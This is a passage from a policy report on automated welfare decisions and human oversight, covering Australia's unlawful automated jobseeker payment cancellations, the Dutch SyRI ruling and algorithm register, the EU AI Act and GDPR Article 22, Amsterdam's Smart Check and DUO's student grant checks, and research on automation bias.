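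It is unclear whether the definition of an evaluative determination became law in the form Santow had criticised. Some power to automate apparently survived, because a September summary on Kate Chaney's website describes NDIS recipients as having to rely on automated processes for some entitlements. A month after the vote, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that nobody had yet validated the algorithm the government planned to use for funding, and that the regulator of medicines and medical devices had not approved it.

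Parliament therefore debated the power to automate before anyone could say how accurate the automated decisions would be. It had done the same with section 6A, the social security provision in force during Robodebt, but members voting in 2026 knew how Robodebt had turned out.

### Penalties for jobseekers

Most unemployed Australians on benefits must complete "mutual obligations", such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework sets the penalties for people who do not. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia decides on the heavier penalties. Outside organisations called employment services providers set most people's tasks and record many of the failures.

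A person who misses a task without a valid reason can receive a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews her about whether she is capable of meeting her obligations. After five, Services Australia assesses the same question, and if it decides that she is capable, she enters the "Penalty Zone". From then on, each failure without a reasonable excuse costs her more:

- First failure: she loses one week's payment.
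- Second failure: she loses two weeks' payment.
- Third failure: she loses the benefit altogether, and must reapply and wait four weeks before payments can resume.

A jobseeker can leave the Penalty Zone by meeting every requirement for three months. Some failures, such as refusing a suitable job, carry financial penalties without any demerits.

A suspension is a separate measure that holds back a payment until the person reconnects with the employment service. In the Penalty Zone, the software suspends payments automatically after a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) criticises automatic suspension because it undermines a person's ability to challenge the penalty. The report recommends that people ideally get five days to reconnect or explain themselves before a suspension. People whose payments are suspended can lose the benefit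 if they do not reconnect or give a valid reason within four weeks.

#### A change of one word

Until April 2022 the law required cancellation after the third failure unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. The explanatory papers gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

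Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once, with no step for considering the second question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had not considered it on their own initiative either. Between April 2022 and July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people.

A public servant had reviewed each of these cases and made a real judgement about the excuse. The cancellations were unlawful because that judgement answered only half of the legal question, and the software treated it as the whole decision. Every cancellation already involved a human, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have exposed the fault.

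Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 per cent of those who unlawfully lost their benefits, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. The software applied the same cancellation rule to everyone who reached the third penalty, so the disparity probably arose earlier, when providers and officials decided who had failed and who had an excuse. The Ombudsman found that Services Australia and DEWR often overturned providers' decisions and that DEWR supervised providers poorly. About a quarter of the 964 people had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading.

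The 2022 mistake came from assumptions inside DEWR. The officials who wanted the amendment believed it only strengthened the legal support for existing practice. They assumed the department's lawyers understood how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed the policy officials understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later explained that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions.

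Services Australia nearly caught the problem before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss the bill was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR replied that the bill was not meant to change any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Later quality checks missed the fault because they concentrated on whether officials had completed and justified decisions properly, and did not compare the software with the law.

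This resembles the exchange between two departments before Robodebt, when officials gradually accepted that no new legislation was necessary. The NACC found deliberate deception in that case. In the case of the jobseeker penalties, the Ombudsman described haste and poor communication, which are less shocking than deception but probably harder to prevent.

#### The safeguard that waited for Robodebt's reforms

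Parliament had foreseen some of the risk. The same 2022 law required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with binding rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and freedom from bias in automated employment services. Stuart Robert, whom Holmes later criticised over Robodebt, promised the framework as minister and told parliament it would give people greater assurance that the services were "administered ethically".

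DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission reported, the secretary put them off to keep them consistent with the Attorney-General's Department's general framework for automated decisions. The government's response to Robodebt therefore delayed a safeguard that parliament had already made compulsory. The Ombudsman reasonably pointed out that the secretary could have issued the rules and revised them later.

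#### Pausing and repairing the system

On 4 July 2024, DEWR's secretary stopped cancellations for repeated failures. The Ombudsman thought this came too long after staff identified the problem. On 24 September, DEWR also paused cancellations for people who had not reconnected within four weeks. The system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under that rule after the secretary decided to pause cancellations. DEWR did not formally tell the Ombudsman about the unlawful cancellations until December 2024, and it announced further pauses in March 2025.

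The consultancy Deloitte examined the computer system between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the Ombudsman, Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. Successive changes had introduced new faults, and the software's logic did not match the law. One of the older errors, which DEWR's technical staff had found in April 2020, had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

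By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,964 to 604 of the 964 people, an average of about A$1,445. That is roughly four weeks of unemployment benefit, so the payments seem to have covered little more than the lost income. Anyone who had missed rent and lost their home as a result had to claim separately and find old records to prove it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, since the agencies had made the mistake. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it and in October 2026 began inviting people to claim for financial and other losses, according to its *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

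The number of victims could be much higher than 964. Kate Allingham, who leads the legal advice network Economic Justice Australia, put it at about 310,000 in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). The figures differ largely because the Ombudsman investigated cancellations for repeated failures, while the larger estimate appears to rest mainly on the rule about reconnecting within four weeks. The Ombudsman acknowledged concerns about that rule but made no finding on how many people it had affected.

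Section 6A makes each automated cancellation a decision of DEWR's secretary. That gave the Ombudsman an office-holder to address and allowed the secretary to halt the system without waiting for parliament. But the Ombudsman, quoted in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, concluded that DEWR had apparently chosen to leave jobseekers with the risk of the consequences of errors instead of accepting it itself. Jobseekers who wanted to object also had little information to use, because Services Australia's letters did not adequately explain why it had penalised them.

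#### The terms of resumption

In December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million to repair the system, most of it for human decision-makers who would consider people's circumstances (The Point, 2026). Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a government paying for human judgement after automation had gone wrong.

Two kinds of decision are due to resume before the new decision-makers are in place, however. In August 2026 DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would resume on 26 October if the software passed its tests. The first is cancelling benefits when people do not reconnect within four weeks. The second is suspending payments to people who refuse a suitable job or do not start one they have accepted. Duggan promised changes to the software, better guidance for decision-makers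 and additional safeguards.

He kept the other penalties on hold until early 2027, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman had found unlawful. In his statement, the government's commitment to human involvement applies to these remaining penalties and to discretion "where required by law". The extent of human judgement therefore depends on how DEWR reads the statute, and its reading was the problem in 2022.

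DEWR confirmed the plan on 19 October and the two powers returned a week later. Five organisations on DEWR's reference group for the system objected, including the Australian Council of Social Service and the National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Services. They said officials had not shown how the new process would prevent unlawful decisions. By their count, the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was bringing back. If that count is right, cancellations of the type that returned first are far more common than those of the type still waiting for the new safeguards, which numbered 985 in more than two years.

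The two sides also disagree about whether anyone will check these cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) claims that people can again lose their whole payment without human oversight. Duggan's reference to guidance for decision-makers, however, implies that an official will be involved. The same article reports that Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, would not say she was confident the system was lawful.

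Some penalties continued throughout the two-year review. According to the reference group members, providers and the automated system could still suspend payments, and people routinely waited more than three hours on DEWR's telephone line for help with unfair penalties. Officials' power to correct suspensions is of limited use if people can't reach them before the rent is due.

DEWR published a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in 2026 and finished consulting on it in September. It was still considering the responses when cancellations resumed, more than four years after parliament ordered the secretary to put the rules in place.

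## Dutch and European rules, and later Dutch systems

On 5 February 2020, eleven months before the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, a court in The Hague stopped another system for finding welfare fraud. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") let municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies combine their records on the residents of a chosen area. The law allowed them to use 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. Software compared the combined records with a risk model and produced reports on people officials might investigate.

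### Why the court stopped SyRI

Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, sued the state, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020). They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life if this is necessary in a democratic society, meaning that the interference is proportionate to its purpose and no less intrusive method would do.

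The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it (Rechtbank Den Haag, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*, 2020, English text). But it held that a government using new technology this way has a special responsibility to balance the benefits fairly against the intrusion, and that the SyRI law did not do so.

The main problem was that the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. They took the danger of discrimination seriously because the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The law also did not require the government to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not correct mistakes they did not know about. Bouter (2020) quotes the central passage, in which the court calls the legislation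 "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

*Annotatie NJ 2020/386* (Dommering, 2020) lists Article 22 of the GDPR, on solely automated decisions, among the provisions relevant to the SyRI case. The court did not decide whether SyRI fell under Article 22, but it found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though an official would investigate before taking any decision. A few months later, the data protection authority took a less strict view of the childcare model. It treated the official's review as enough to take the selections outside Article 22, though it was applying a different law from the court.

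The case dates from 2018, and the judges relied on the convention and on what the government had told them about SyRI. The childcare scandal did not cause the ruling, though the judges had no doubt read about it, since a state secretary had resigned over it in December 2019. The ruling also did not depend on a lack of human involvement, because officials investigated the reports themselves.

Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief to the court. ASIL reports that he called the judgment a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems. Bouter considered the victory a sham in practice. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the court had not forbidden public bodies to combine data under a better law, and in 2024 the senate passed one that lets several partnerships of police, tax and other authorities combine theirs.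 Privacy groups had nicknamed it "Super SyRI".

### The public algorithm register

The government's public register of algorithms is much more closely connected to the scandal. It followed a motion by the MP Jesse Klaver during the House's proceedings on the 2020 parliamentary report. In the register, public bodies describe the algorithms they use, including each one's purpose.

The Dutch algorithm register contained 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). These totals do not show how complete the register is, because nobody has a reliable count of the algorithms the government uses. The state secretary, Eddie van Marum, asked the government's auditors to examine the quality and completeness of the entries.

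Public bodies are not required to enter their algorithms in the register. MPs had asked van Marum to consider making it a legal duty, and he replied that he did not think the time was right "(yet)". He preferred agreements between public bodies and a set of standards that auditors could check. The voluntary approach has been slow. In July 2023 the government promised that the register would be up to date in 2025 and include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to Ministerie van Financiën (2025). In March 2026 the data protection authority was still warning about a lack of progress and found that organisations often wrongly described AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

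Central government now aims to register its tools for selecting people by risk before the end of 2026. Under the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), agencies may leave out details that fraudsters could misuse, such as the selection criteria. The concern about misuse is reasonable, but an outsider would need to see the criteria more than any other detail. An entry for the childcare risk model that left out its indicators would have hidden the use of nationality. The SyRI judges objected to much the same secrecy, and a court can at least demand more information than the public register contains.

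Some tools may also be missing because their owners do not recognise them as risk selection. In a June 2026 letter, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties acknowledges that agencies find it hard to tell ordinary selection from risk selection, which involves profiling people.

### Supervision and meaningful human involvement

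The coalition agreement of December 2021, the first after the cabinet fell, promised a supervisor to check government algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. The government gave this work to the data protection authority, with €1 million in 2023 and larger sums planned for later years (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The authority's new department started in January 2023. Its tasks are to coordinate supervision, identify risks and support other regulators (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023). The data protection authority can still punish anyone only with the powers it already had under the GDPR, which it had used to fine the tax authority.

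A European judgment soon made the authority's work on Article 22 more important. In the *Schufa* case of December 2023, about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the final decision depends heavily on it, even when a person formally makes that final decision. Governments could therefore no longer assume that a system fell outside Article 22 because an official signed the decision.

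In October 2024 the authority advised the finance ministry on what this meant for risk selection, in a document that the Eerste Kamer has published. A public body may use software to choose files for review without a specific law if it meets five conditions:

- It has looked for possible discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- It checks for discrimination again at regular intervals.
- Any legal effects follow only after meaningful human involvement.
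- Selection has no other significant effect on the person.
- If a decision follows, the person can find out about the selection.

The childcare risk model would probably have failed at least three of these, because the tax authority had not properly examined the risk of discrimination beforehand, parents did not know about the selection, and new applicants could wait months for their first payment.

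The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has applied the same conditions to the tax authority's current systems. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* asks the tax authority for a plan and describes what the regulator expects. The regulator has also placed the tax authority under several years of closer supervision, partly because of its risk selection tools.

How other agencies compare is less certain. The consultancies Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra & Partners interviewed public service agencies in 2025, and the interior ministry responded to their findings the following June. The agencies said that an employee always examines a selected file before anyone takes a decision with legal effects. The ministry concluded that there was "always" meaningful human involvement, but this goes beyond the evidence. The study was small, and the ministry itself warned against generalising from it.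 The interviews also established only that a person handles each file, which was true of the childcare model too.

The results on the other conditions were worse. Agencies had taken first steps towards testing for bias but did not test systematically. They did not tell people in their decisions that software had selected the file, though some agencies were working on this. The MPs Barbara Kathmann and Jesse Six Dijkstra had called on the government to inform people in every such case. The government promised to provide general information in privacy statements by the end of 2026. It decided to wait on individual letters until it had a study of algorithmic decisions and administrative law, which was due in October 2026. A parent in the position of the childcare victims would therefore probably still not learn from the decision that a model had selected her.

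The data protection authority has also written guidance on making human involvement meaningful, which the government announced in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The guidance covers the reviewers, the design of the tool, the working process and the organisation's responsibility for them. An agency should ask, for instance, whether reviewers have enough time and can reject the output without getting into trouble. This is close to what critics of token review have asked for, but the authority describes the document as an aid. Several consultation respondents asked about its legal status and wanted clearer definitions, including of what counts as a decision, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). An agency does not break the law merely by ignoring the guidance, although it might find it harder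 to defend its process under Article 22.

The government's standard method for assessing an algorithm's effect on human rights has a similar weakness. The July 2026 letter on digital policy reports that the depth of these assessments varies greatly. MPs had also asked for an enforceable scientific standard for government models. Researchers at Leiden University concluded that a tool for reflection and discussion would be more suitable, and the government accepted this. An official can take part in such a discussion and then change nothing, although it may be right that no single standard fits every model.

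### Proportionality and hardship in general law

None of these reforms would have helped a parent if the official handling her case believed the law required her to repay everything. A bill called the *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* was meant to deal with that problem by amending the Algemene wet bestuursrecht (Awb), the general law on how Dutch public bodies make decisions.

In the bill's draft explanatory memorandum, *Memorie van toelichting wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* (2023), the government names the childcare affair as the main example of damaged trust and refers to the question of whether administrative law could prevent another. The law firm VBK traces the bill to the affair in *Wetsvoorstel 'Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb' in consultatie*. The firm lists better service, more attention to individual circumstances and easier ways to settle disputes among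 the bill's aims.

The most important change concerns proportionality. Under the existing general law, a public body with discretion must not take a decision whose harm is out of proportion to its purpose. The draft would extend this test to cases where a statute leaves no discretion, as a last resort against disproportionately harsh results. Under that rule, an official would have had to consider whether a small shortfall justified reclaiming a whole year's benefit.

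The government consulted the public until August 2024. Some of the organisations that would have to apply the wider test opposed it, including a regional water authority. On 23 June 2026 the interior minister told MPs that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages, taking more account of what agencies could manage, but he gave no date (Heerma, 2026). Five and a half years after the first parliamentary report, the reform most directly based on it had still not reached parliament as a bill.

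Parliament has acted faster on particular benefits. In 2020 it added a hardship clause to the law on childcare benefit and similar payments. On 2 July 2026 the lower house passed a separate bill on enforcing social security rules, according to a voting list published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. The upper house then had to consider it. Ceder and Neijenhuis (2026), in *Motie van de leden Ceder en Neijenhuis*, noted that the bill writes into law what judges had already decided about proportionality and about urgent reasons for not reclaiming money. The two MPs wanted the government to review how the law was working within two years of its taking effect.

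These changes give officials more power to depart from a rule, which is a large part of the human responsibility norm. It is less clear how they would work where software makes the whole decision. In 2024 the data protection authority advised that the automated process itself must also take people's interests into account. A programmer can provide for hardships that someone has foreseen, such as a missed payment of under €100. For any other hardship, the person affected still needs to reach an official who is allowed to decide differently.

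### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply across the European Union. It treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities are meant to use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. For such a system, the main duties are:

- Human oversight: the supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. The authority must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and power.
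- Impact assessment: before first using the system, the authority must work out whom it could harm, how staff will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong.
- Notice: the authority must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them.
- Explanation: a person whom the decision significantly affects can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

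The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt or the Dutch software that calculated and reclaimed childcare benefit. The risk classification model would have counted as AI because it used machine learning. An argument that the model only chose files for review, and did not assess eligibility, would probably fail, because the review was an assessment of eligibility and the Act gives little leeway to listed systems that profile people.

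These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification and will probably be delayed as well. Authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design before then. This gives agencies some reason not to redesign old, poorly understood systems.

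The Netherlands must also decide who will enforce the Act. In April 2026 the cabinet told parliament how it planned to divide supervision (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026) and opened a public consultation on the necessary Dutch law. A month earlier, the data protection authority had urged the cabinet to hurry.

#### How far the Dutch case influenced the Act

The drafting history only partly supports the claim, often made by politicians and campaigners, that the AI Act was a response to the childcare scandal. The European Commission published its proposal in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned. The proposal already contained the high-risk category for public benefits and the duty of human oversight, and there is no sign that the scandal led to either provision. The Commission had been preparing the law for more than a year, and its expert group had recommended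 human oversight and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights in April 2019.

The case that the Dutch scandal influenced the AI Act is stronger for the duties added after the Commission's proposal. The proposal did not require public authorities to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, and it gave individuals no right to an explanation. The European Parliament added both in its negotiating position of June 2023. A year earlier, while Parliament was working on the Act, a group of its members had submitted a formal question to the Commission entitled "The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms".

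But that does not show that they added the two duties because of the scandal. Civil society organisations had been asking for similar rules for other reasons, and the final Act does not mention the Dutch case. At most, the record shows that the scandal gave supporters of these amendments a powerful example.

#### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, in a bill separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. The existing article states a right and then lists exceptions, whereas the new version would list when organisations may take automated decisions. It would also clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

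Privacy advocates worry that a list of permissions would protect people less than a right does. The effect on welfare agencies would probably be small, because they rely mainly on the exception for decisions that a law authorises, which the proposal keeps. In June 2026 the Dutch government was still using the existing article to judge its own risk selection tools.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

While national and European politicians worked on general rules, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair version of the kind of model that had caused so much trouble. Its model, Smart Check, scored new applications for social assistance and marked those that deserved further investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and choose them more accurately. It also wanted to find mistakes before paying benefits, so they wouldn't turn into debts.

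The city later gave reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw access to the model and its test results. By their account, published in June 2025, the developers had clearly studied earlier failures. They chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and whether they had applied for benefits before. They left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided obvious substitutes such as postcodes. They trained the model on data from about 3,400 earlier investigations.

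The developers then tested whether the model wrongly flagged people in some groups more often than in others. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often, even though it had no data on nationality. The tax authority had the same problem after it removed its nationality indicator. The bias probably came from the earlier investigations, in which city employees had decided whom to suspect. The developers reweighted the training examples, and most of the difference disappeared in further tests.

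In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly marked Dutch citizens and women more often. The numbers in each group were fairly small, so the new bias may have been partly due to chance. The model's main purpose was to reduce the number of people investigated and improve accuracy, but it selected more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023.

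The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had objected from the beginning to treating applicants as suspects at all. Removing bias from the system would not have resolved this objection, because applicants would still have been treated as suspects, even if equally so.

Unlike the tax authority, Amsterdam looked for discrimination before and during use, consulted the people affected, let outsiders examine the results and stopped when those results were poor. No law forced it to stop. An identifiable politician made the decision and explained it, which is roughly what the human responsibility norm requires. The city then went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. This restored human judgement, but it is doubtful whether it made the process fairer, since the first model had learned its bias from earlier human choices.

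### The student grant checks

The student finance agency DUO did much less to learn from the scandal. Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home, and some claim it falsely. From 2012 DUO used a simple points system to decide whom to check. Students received a higher risk score in three circumstances:

- They attended a vocational college instead of a university.
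- They were younger.
- They lived close to their parents' address.

Employees chose some of the students with high scores, and inspectors visited their homes to see whether they really lived there. A student who failed the check had to repay the extra grant and usually pay a fine.

DUO had never properly established that the criteria predicted fraud, though each has a certain logic. Someone who has supposedly moved out to a house two streets away, for example, may well be living at home. Students with a migration background were also more likely to meet the criteria. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that almost all the students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the education minister, suspended the system and asked PwC to investigate. PwC found that students with a migration background had been much more likely to be checked, and on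 1 March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination.

The data protection authority reached a similar conclusion that November. It found that DUO had checked 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 based partly on the scores, and had no objective justification for the distinctions it made. The selection was therefore discriminatory and unlawful.

On the same day, Eppo Bruins, Dijkgraaf's successor, announced that the government would return the reclaimed grants and fines to more than 10,000 current and former students. It set aside €61 million, or roughly €6,000 each. The students did not have to show that they had lived away from home. The government decided not to rely on DUO's evidence, even where a student had probably broken the rules, because DUO had obtained it through discriminatory selection.

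This remedy was much simpler than the childcare compensation programme. The government promised repayment about 17 months after the first press reports, and it did not have to assess every person's history. Some people who had cheated got their money back, and a standard refund does little for someone who gave up a course because of the debt. But the government knew how much it had taken from each student, so it could return that amount without a long dispute about who was a real victim.

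DUO's record before the press reports is more worrying, because it kept using the system for almost two and a half years after the cabinet had resigned over a scandal involving an unfair selection of suspects. The employees who chose the students and the inspectors who visited them could have noticed whom they were mostly dealing with, but neither group corrected the pattern. An individual inspector would see only whether one student's toothbrush and clothes were in the room, and could report that accurately even if the student had been chosen unfairly.

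The later laws might not cover such a system either. DUO assigned points using rules that people had written, so the AI Act probably would not apply. The interior ministry seems aware of the gap and is helping to develop a national standard for testing profiling algorithms outside the Act for discrimination.

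## What research finds about human oversight and public trust

The AI Act, the Dutch guidance on human involvement and Kate Chaney's bill all depend on an official noticing when software is wrong and changing the result. Psychologists have long doubted that people do this reliably. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to defer to a machine and stop checking independently. A person may miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, or follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence.

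A related worry is selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice only when it fits a stereotype. The OECD lists both as errors that civil servants may make if they use AI to design policy, and calls for more research.

### The Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that research on AI in government should take these biases seriously and also study how citizens respond to algorithmic decisions.

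In the first study, 605 participants read predictions of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted the predictions. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The algorithm group did not follow the prediction more often than the expert group, as we would expect it to if people trust machines too readily.

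The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this about as much with a human expert's advice as with an algorithm's, so the algorithm neither caused nor removed the prejudice.

For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the cabinet. The civil servants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert and showed no selective adherence. The two scholars suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

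If the researchers are right, this is a rare sign that the backlash changed how officials treat a machine's advice. But they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so they have no earlier result for comparison. Civil servants may always have been more careful than the general public. Discrimination by government was also in the news, so the civil servants may have guessed what the experiment was about and answered more carefully than they would at work.

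The finding on automation bias also shows only that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. They could still have trusted both too much. The finding does not explain the Dutch scandal very well either, because the officials who reviewed applications never saw the scores.

### Reviewers with more experience

In a larger test, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Each received recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased.

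These reviewers departed from the advice almost half the time, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but they did not depart from it more often when it was unfair. A fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). In this experiment, improving the system therefore helped more than having a person check it.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American state and county systems, uses the documented rate at which reviewers reject recommendations to decide whether oversight is merely nominal. A rate near zero is a reasonable warning sign, though it could also mean that the system is usually right. Reviewers who often reject recommendations are willing to disagree, but they may not be disagreeing in the right cases. To find out, an agency would have to re-examine a sample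 of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a screening tool predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Staff use the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate. After a technical fault produced some wrong scores, researchers found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Another study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), compared the workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation was about 9 percentage points. It would have been about 20 if staff had always followed the tool.

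These workers knew things about the family, such as what the caller had told them, so they could sometimes tell that a score made no sense. They also had the authority to act on that judgment. Assessors in Australia's aged care programme often have similar knowledge of the person they are assessing, but the funding tool gave them no way to override it.

It is hard to know which of these results is typical. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, concludes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. There is especially little evidence about welfare officials who decide real claims.

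### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

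A requirement for human involvement is easy to satisfy by adding a person who approves everything. In the Dutch childcare case, an official's review was enough to take the model's selections outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it did not give parents a reviewer who could question the model.

Discretion does not necessarily help either, because people often use it badly. Green cites London police officers who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score.

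The third approach asks for more, but Green doubts that its usual methods work. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training. He thinks the underlying problem is that agencies buy an algorithm because it is supposed to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than predicting the outcome themselves.

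Green also objects that a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. He discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to change one, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter.

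Green also argues that oversight moves blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but he holds the chief and the software companies more responsible because they had put an unreliable system into use.

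Robodebt supports the first of these two objections better than the second. Officials apparently found a faulty calculation acceptable because they expected appeals to correct inaccurate debts. But public blame fell on ministers and senior officials rather than junior staff. This may be because investigators traced the failures to the scheme's design, which does not happen after every wrong decision.

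Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review this justification, and the agency could not use the system without democratic approval. People would then exercise their judgement earlier, when they could still reject the whole system. This would probably have been more useful against income averaging than an override in each case, although officials who had misled Cabinet about the scheme might have misled a public review too.

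### What effective oversight would require

Defenders of human oversight largely accept that a nominal reviewer is useless, but they disagree with Green about how much a well-placed one could achieve. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists skills, training and the ability to correct the system's outputs among the requirements for oversight, and notes that a team can share the work. The AI Act will impose similar requirements on public authorities.

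Meeting these conditions takes more than naming a reviewer. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide or a workable way to override the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) objects that the Act makes the supplier responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as how reviews are run.

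A reviewer also needs to look beyond the individual case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of software that evaluates job applicants from their interviews. In this example, overseers have to check whether the evaluation suits the individual applicant, whether the software works properly for groups of applicants, and whether its results are discriminatory. The paper also warns that overseers may miss failures if there are many applicants and little time. The Dutch student grant inspectors saw one home at a time, so they could at best check the individual case.

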